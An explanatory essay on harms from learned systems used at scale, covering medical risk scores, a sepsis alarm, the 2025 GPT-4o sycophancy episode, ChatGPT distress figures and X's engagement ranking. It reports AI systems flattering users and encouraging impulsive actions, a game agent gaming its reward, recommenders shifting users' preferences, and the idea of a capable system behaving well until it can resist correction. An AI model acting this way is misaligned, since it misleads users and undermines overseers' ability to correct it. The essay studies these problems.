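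There was also some coupling between the cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard to organize if the remote-assistance system handles each car separately.

### Whether correction comes too late

The blackout supports the premise about joint errors but counts against the one about late correction. Waymo paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over. Within days, it was sending the whole fleet an update with more information about power cuts. Shared software can make every copy of a system fail together, but it also lets the operator stop or repair them all at once, whereas a thousand different machines would be much slower to fix.

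Developers can catch some problems even earlier. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce the bad behavior, even if it hasn't done so, then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes another approach, in which a new model continues conversations sampled from earlier use. This approach can miss failures that arise only when a model gains new abilities or permissions, which is when a forecast would be most valuable. Also, only the developers have the best data for it.

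Faults are most likely to be corrected late when nobody can see the harm as it happens. Drivers stuck behind a stalled driverless car notice it immediately, but a patient whom a risk score has wrongly ranked as healthy may never find out. Delay adds to the harm. The chatbot that gives 1,000 harmful answers a day would give 3,000 if its developer took three days to find the fault, and over a million if its developer took three years.

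Stopping the system may not end the harm either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that one action by an AI system could start failures that continue through existing links between institutions and infrastructure, even after the system is no longer active. So the premise about late correction needs separate evidence for each system on how soon people would notice a problem, whether they could stop the system, and whether the harm would then end.

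### Benefits and baselines

An obvious objection is that wide use multiplies benefits as well as harms. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct use, *h* the harm of an error and *e* the error rate. The net benefit of N uses is then

N × [(1 − e)b − eh]

Whether this is positive doesn't depend on N, so reach alone can't turn a beneficial system into a harmful one. If a correct answer is worth $1, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong and costs $500, each use brings a net gain of about 50 cents on average, and a billion uses bring about $499 million.

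That is right, and it limits what follows from the argument, because a system can do serious harm and still be worth having. But the same billion uses include a million errors that cost $500 million in all, and the people who bear those costs may not be the ones who benefit. The formula also works only if harm stays proportional to the number of errors, which is no longer true once errors overwhelm a rescue crew.

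Whether correlation helps or harms can depend on the quality of the information the models share. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The models had an estimate of the asset's true value, and the price stayed closer to that value as their share of the market grew. The researchers then told every model in every round, through the same commentary, that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With this commentary, the price moved further from the true value as the models' share grew. When they made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times the baseline.

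Adding more models would not have diluted a shared mistake either. In a separate test, Ross and colleagues compared how seven models traded in 64 scenarios and removed the part of each model's behavior that followed the gap between price and value. The remaining behavior was correlated across models, and more strongly among the more capable ones. They estimate that averaging over any number of such models would leave about half of a single model's variance. They tested this only in finance and leave open whether it holds elsewhere.

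The other objection is that a learned rule usually replaces a person or a simpler rule, and these also make mistakes. If human operators would get stuck 2% of the time and the machines get stuck 1% of the time, the machines halve the number of failures. When harm is proportional to the number of failures, they also halve the harm.

A lower average failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm when failures can overwhelm the people who deal with them. A thousand people who fail independently 2% of the time would have an average of 20 failures a day, and the crew of 30 would leave an average of 0.03 unattended. The perfectly correlated machines fail half as often but leave an average of 9.7 unattended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that, even without a sudden shock, decisions can get worse overall when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm,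 even if it is more accurate for each of them alone.

Human errors aren't independent either. A snowstorm, for example, makes every driver in a city more likely to make a mistake. The AI system may also have replaced a rule that was just as uniform, such as a points table that every bank in a country used to assess loan applications. A fair comparison therefore needs the error rate, the harm per error and the correlation between errors for both the new system and the one it replaces.

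### What present failures show about later systems

The evidence that learned rules go wrong comes from existing systems, and some philosophers use similar evidence to assess more capable ones. In early 2023, ChatGPT still confidently stated falsehoods, and users could get it to give offensive answers, although OpenAI had used human ratings to train it not to do either. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race.

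Lack of skill doesn't explain the boat's behavior well, since finishing the race is easier than finding the loop. ChatGPT and the boat agent had different training and did very different things, so such failures don't seem to depend on one design. Their developers found such behavior hard to predict, and ChatGPT's was hard to fix despite a strong commercial reason to fix it. This evidence supports the premise that learned rules go wrong and gives some support to the premise that correction is slow. But it doesn't show how far the errors would spread or whether they would happen together.

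The philosophical case for worrying about advanced AI goes further, arguing that more capable systems would find more ways to score well without doing the intended task, and that their work would be harder to check. A system that understood its own situation might behave well until it was able to resist correction. Neither ChatGPT nor the boat agent did anything like that, so this step depends on assumptions about what a capable planner would do, and two examples can't show how likely it is. Greater capability could also help, because ChatGPT's bad answers came partly from generalizing poorly from its ratings, and a better model might generalize more reliably.

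Misbehavior also makes a system less useful, so companies have a reason not to deploy a system that misbehaves. This offers some protection against simple rules as well, but only when buyers can see the fault. The X-ray classifier that did worst in Indiana had looked best on data from the hospitals whose X-rays it was trained on.

The same case for concern about advanced AI contrasts it with ordinary accidents, which are usually limited in time and place. This is true of a single machine in a single factory, but much less clear for a rule that runs in a million places at once, because the same accident can happen in all of them and continue until somebody notices.

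## Reach: medical risk scores and agreeable chatbots

The effect of reach (how many people one system serves) is easiest to see in systems that do very little. A medical risk score is a number, and a chatbot without tools only produces text, so a person decides what happens next. Copies of the system also don't react to one another. If such a system does serious harm, it does so by making the same mistake with a great many people.

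### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These services are expensive, so health systems use software tools to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

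The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the following year. Its inputs include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program. For scores between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's doctor decided.

The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the tool's inputs and its training objective, which outsiders rarely see in commercial software.

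The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with a median score, care later cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. All of these lower spending on a sick person, and therefore the person's score.

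To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Over three years, the hospital had about 100,000 yearly scores, around 3,000 of them above the cut-off, so the change would have meant roughly 860 more selections of Black patients.

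A better tool probably wouldn't reach 46.5%, because the swap uses patients' actual health, which a tool has to predict, and only ever moves Black patients up. The researchers also trained new predictors on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first, so the new target made the tool somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

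This is a clear case of misspecification, because the tool's objective was to predict cost and it did that well. The problem was in the training data from the start, whereas goal misgeneralization only appears when conditions change. Omar reports in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer responded by pointing to the tool's accuracy at its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure underserved patients got effective care. The choice of target had some basis, since sicker people tend to cost more. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost prediction as its measure of accuracy when it compared the ten most widely used tools.

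The figure of 200 million counts everyone these tools score. The number of people harmed is smaller, because most scores are far from a cut-off. The figure matters because most of the industry had chosen the same target, so a hospital that switched suppliers could easily have ended up with the same mistake.

Doctors could have corrected the list, but did so only slightly. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. A single doctor probably sees too few patients to notice a pattern that took tens of thousands of records to establish.

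Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a new version that predicted a mixture of cost and health. It reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Obermeyer put the reduction at 84% in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. Neither article reports whether the new version reached hospitals.

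### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, a logistic regression, which is about as simple as a learned rule gets:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

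Each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics, and each *b* is a weight set during training. The formula adds up the weighted facts and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't predict what will happen if a nurse acts on the warning or ignores it.

University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) report an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing and much worse than Epic's own figure. The model often gave false alarms and missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The study included 2,552 sepsis cases, so the model missed about 1,700.

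Epic disputed the study, partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition of sepsis. But that definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to hospitals or patients.

If the target was wrong, that part of the fault was misspecification, as with the cost predictions. Using antibiotic orders as a predictor was a different problem. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an order is a good proxy for sepsis in old records but gives little early warning. A model that reliably detected what doctors already suspected would be close to goal misgeneralization.

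The rest is probably best described as capability failure, because the model's performance varied so much between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

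Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and it is trained on each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems. When the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version still performed moderately well, but the old one did not.

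False alarms remain common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The cut-off needed to catch 60% ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A single national cut-off would have the same problem as the X-ray network that worked at one hospital but missed nearly every case of edema at another.

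According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the better, newer version by August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

It isn't clear how much harm the original did. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on deaths, and hospital staff look for sepsis with or without a warning. A case the model misses does extra harm if staff were relying on it. False alarms do harm if they take time away from other patients or lead staff to ignore true ones. Without a figure for the harm per hospital, nobody can calculate the total.

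### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too much. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Unlike patients with a bad risk score, ChatGPT users could see that something had changed. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

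A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company thinks this happened:

1. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large amount of text, and trains it to imitate good answers.
2. Reinforcement learning follows, with several reward signals that score the model's answers to prompts. These cover questions such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
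3. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT.
4. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal rewarded agreement. Together with other changes, it weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer earns the higher reward, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer earns more whenever the weight on user ratings is above one third.

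OpenAI called this an early assessment. The same update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and the company thought each change might have contributed. If the assessment is broadly right, the fault was misspecification, because training rewarded the flattery. A habit of agreeing would be enough to explain the behavior, without any plan by the model to win users over.

The update passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured sycophancy. Results on mathematics, coding and general chat mostly looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this.

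OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. The first group seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training, so a flattering model would do well. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that approval was the wrong thing to measure.

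OpenAI went with the positive results despite the testers' doubts and started the rollout on Thursday, April 24. It finished on Friday and decided by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days, whereas hospitals were still using the original sepsis model years after the Michigan study. OpenAI could change the model for everyone at once, and the fault was visible in ordinary conversations.

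The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when its metrics are good.

### What agreeable answers do to people

The rollback dealt with an extreme case, but milder sycophancy was common across the industry. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

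The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit conflicts and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

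Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. The table gives the difference in ratings between the sycophantic and critical groups.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
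| Imagined conflict, with the reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants in the sycophantic group felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of the sycophantic group apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the critical group. Neither a warmer tone nor whether the reply was labeled as coming from an AI significantly affected these judgments, although people trusted the reply less when they thought an AI wrote it.

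Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use the same source again. This fits OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, because training on what users like in the moment tends to produce more flattery. Ranking social media posts by how people react to them raises a similar problem.

The experiments compared taking someone's side with criticizing them and had no neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much may have come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The team had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In the live chat, it's unclear who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Participants reported their intentions right after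 one conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted or changed what they did.

Other experiments found related effects on beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. They concluded that people prefer sycophantic chatbots and fail to recognize the flattery, which could create echo chambers that make users more extreme and overconfident. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problem-solving tasks with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and the less sycophantic one corrected significantly more of their wrong beliefs.

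Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and she expects a chatbot to agree 90% of the time if it's right and 30% of the time if it's wrong. Each time the chatbot agrees, she should triple her odds, so after four agreements they are 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if the chatbot actually agrees 90% of the time either way, its agreement contains no information and the chance is still 50%.

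*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a test of this idea in which people used a chatbot while trying to discover a hidden rule. A popular chatbot's default behavior made them more confident but did not help them find the rule.

Warning users that a chatbot may be sycophantic may reduce the harm. In simulations from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who suspected sycophancy became confident in false beliefs much less often, because they could quickly detect extreme sycophancy and discount it. But sycophancy still did some harm, and real people may not update their beliefs as carefully as simulated users. Merely labeling a reply as AI-written, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, doesn't warn users about flattery.

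The effect also depends on how sycophantic the chatbot is. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who used an ordinary chatbot became less polarized than a control group on at least one measure. A version designed to be more sycophantic had no clear effect on that measure. Making a chatbot more agreeable may therefore remove any moderating effect it has on people's views before causing visible harm.

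### Counting users in distress

For most people, a bit of undeserved praise probably does little damage. It could matter much more to someone with delusions or thoughts of suicide, and a system with enough users will have many people in that position. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, which gives these numbers:

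| What conversations showed | Share of weekly users | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several of these signs, so adding them up would count some people twice.

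The numbers also depend heavily on how accurate the detection is. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases, and when cases are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the total. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, false alarms would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people a week in the table. The system will also miss some people, so the true number could be higher or lower.

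Small trials can easily miss problems in these groups. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 50% chance of including none of them. Even a trial with 100,000 users would include only about 70 such people, and their experiences would barely affect an average rating.

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts exist in every large population, so any service with 800 million users will have many users who experience them. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, especially if they have nobody else to talk to or can't get an appointment. In that case, the rate of distress could be higher among users than in the general population even if the chatbot did no harm, or even if it helped.

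To find out whether ChatGPT worsens people's mental health, researchers would need to know how users fared over time and how they would have fared without it. They could follow similar users and non-users, or compare people who happened to get different versions of the model. The April 2025 update might have allowed the second comparison, since OpenAI changed the model for nearly everyone within days, but five days is a short period and many other things affect people's mental health from week to week.

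The counts do show how many people a bad answer could affect. OpenAI estimated that its latest update led to 65% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about self-harm and suicide. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to cause failures, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would probably overstate the number affected. The real failure rate should be lower, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

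Some failures show up only over a long conversation in which no single message is alarming. In a later post, OpenAI called recognizing this kind of risk "a difficult, long-term challenge".

On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They allege that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits. OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect, that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that it will keep working with experts on further safeguards.

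## Recommender systems that rank by predicted engagement

ChatGPT became more flattering after OpenAI added users' ratings to its training. Social media companies have relied on their users' reactions for much longer. A *recommender system* is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. On social media it usually ranks posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning how likely the person is to like, reply, share or keep watching. The system only orders posts, but it does so for every user each time they open the app.

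### How a feed scores two posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to examine because it publishes much of its ranking code. In August 2026 it also released the weights it gives to different reactions, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A walk-through of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), describes roughly these steps for the "For You" feed:

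1. The system collects a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A neural network makes about 60 predictions for each post. Most are probabilities that this user will do a particular thing, such as like the post, reply to it or report it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals, for example by marking down repeated posts from one author, and shows about 35 of the highest-scoring posts.

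The third step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a recommender can show a user either a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's insult aimed at the user's political party. The table uses five of X's weights, listed in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), and made-up probabilities.

| Reaction | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
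| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.146 | | 0.287 |

The insult scores almost twice as high as the photo, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. X also cuts the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter. That lowers the insult's score to 0.215, which is still well above the photo's.

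The weights apply to predictions about one user, not to counts of what other users have done. A report has 468 times the weight of a like, but this does not mean that one report cancels out 468 likes, as some people concluded. X also makes some weights large to compensate for how rare the reactions are. A small change in the probability of a rare reaction can still decide the ranking. If the chance of a report rose from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, the insult would score only 0.100 even before the discount, and the photo would rank above it.

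X's published code also includes a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. With this bonus, the friend's photo scores 0.296 and comes first. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" and that boosting it for friends' posts had, by his own estimate, reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He called it a 15-fold boost, but the code adds 15 to the original weight of 5, a fourfold increase.

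### Looking one step ahead

X's network scores each post without taking the other candidates into account. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes the same design in an earlier release. Later steps compare posts to keep the feed varied, but none estimates how a post will affect what the user thinks or does next week. Like the DeepMind chess network, X's system makes a one-step choice, but the chess network's scores estimate the chance of eventually winning, while X's scores predict only how the user will react to the post in front of them.

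Some companies train their recommenders to increase viewing over a longer period. Suppose one video would keep a user watching for 10 minutes today and have no later effect, while another would hold her for only 4 minutes but lead her to watch an extra minute a day for the next 30 days. A system that ranks by today's viewing would pick the first video, but one that ranks by viewing over the whole month would pick the second, which adds 34 minutes in total. The score would be the same whether the extra minutes came from a cookery course she was glad to have found or from a new grievance.

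*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend of training recommender systems on long-term engagement, usually with reinforcement learning, and cites work by YouTube and Meta. A system trained this way may still make only one-step choices when it runs, but its training has favored recommendations that increase later engagement by changing the user. Training on immediate reactions leaves out these later effects.

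### A wrong objective or a wrongly learned goal?

Engagement is a poor guide to what people say they value. Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 active X users in the United States about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and collected their feeds with a browser extension in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow tended to match their values, but posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. 404 Media reports that the conflict was concentrated in replies, which made up 6.8% of interactions. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, and replied to things that annoyed them.

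Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further and says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That seems too broad, given how rare replies were. The study was also observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch, although Bier's account of the reply predictor also suggests that they did.

Other studies found similar gaps:

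- Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's algorithm with a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.
- In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set up feeds around values they chose themselves. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds.
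- Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. When they designed a feed for an imaginary person, it was of higher quality than an engagement-maximizing one, and they found it more satisfying. The researchers had deliberately chosen people with such a gap, but they had to exclude only four for not having one.

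If the intended goal was to show people what they value, this is mostly misspecification. The network's task was to predict replies, so correctly predicting an angry reply was not an error. People at X decided to give a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) also treats such cases as a specification problem, in which developers reward a result, such as accurate predictions of clicks, but cannot list which ways of getting it are acceptable.

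X's formula already counted all replies as good, so the network didn't have to learn replies as a proxy for approval. It would be goal misgeneralization if X had instead trained the network on people's considered opinions of posts, and the network had learned "likely to get a reply" as a proxy that later stopped matching those opinions. Something like this could happen in a system trained on user surveys.

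If X wanted people to spend more time on the site and see more adverts, the system worked as intended, and the objection is to the company's goal rather than to a mistake in the system. A subscription service has a somewhat stronger reason to care whether people are glad they watched something, since those who aren't may cancel.

Engagement ranking is weak evidence that networks learn wrong goals from correct objectives. It is much better evidence that a system that predicts only people's next reaction can direct a great deal of their attention to things they say they don't want. Some of these faults are also easy to correct once a company decides to do so. X, for example, could change one weight for all its users.

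### Do feeds make people easier to predict?

Stuart Russell has made the bolder claim that algorithms trained to get clicks change people so that their clicks become more predictable. This would get the algorithms more clicks. For example, if a user clicks on half of the sports videos and half of the political videos she sees, the system gets a click 50% of the time whichever kind it shows her. If she comes to click on 90% of political videos and no sports videos, the system can show her only politics and get a click 90% of the time.

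Training can produce this behavior only if recommendations can change what people like and the training process favors recommendations that lead to more clicks later. Krueger and colleagues tested when the second condition holds.

In their simplest experiment, a program repeatedly guessed two random numbers, each of which averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if the program guessed more than 0.5 for one, the other would be zero in the next round, and so easy to guess. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn this trick, because the training corrected only the errors in the current round. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With enough copies, the programs often learned to make the bad guess, because those that had made their own later rounds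 easier scored better when the loop compared them.

A company does something similar when it tests several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the most active users a month later, even if each version only predicts the next click.

Setting a system to maximize only immediate reward is not a reliable safeguard either. In another of these experiments, an agent set up this way could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. It should never have made this trade, but with one standard training method and no outer loop, it settled on making it 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last action, so the method credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had earned.

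Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The outer loop made the site's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user. A feed can therefore make its audience more predictable by driving people away, without changing anyone's interests.

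Carroll, Russell and colleagues looked more closely at changes in preferences. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users whose taste was near either of two points on the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. All the users started with tastes away from those two points.

The researchers trained one recommender to maximize engagement with the next choice and another to maximize engagement over the long term. The long-term recommender moved users strongly towards one region, and the other did so much less. A third recommender also had a long-term objective, but with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives each recommender's total score, first by users' tastes at the time and then by their original tastes.

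| Recommender | Score by users' current tastes | Score by users' original tastes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

A company that measured only engagement would see the long-term recommender as the best of the three. Judged by the users' original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might be reluctant to accept.

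In both simulations, stronger optimization changed users more. Krueger and colleagues found that the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only once predictions were more than 60% accurate, so a weak recommender may predict too poorly to have this effect. These results are evidence that optimization strength matters even for systems that don't plan.

But in both simulations, the researchers designed the users so that recommendations could change them. Carroll and colleagues also chose conditions in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and wrote that the extent of unwanted influence in practice had "yet to be measured". The main field experiments since then have measured people's opinions and behavior, not whether people became easier to predict. Russell's specific claim is therefore plausible for systems with long-term training, but unproven.

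The weaker claim that feeds change people has better evidence. A system can change people without an incentive to do so. X's network isn't rewarded for changing anyone's politics, but it still determines which political posts people read.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative field experiment. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Before it began, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could test both the effect of switching the algorithm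 on and the effect of switching it off.

The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
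| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects. It moved people in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of political attitudes. Neither change had a significant effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other.

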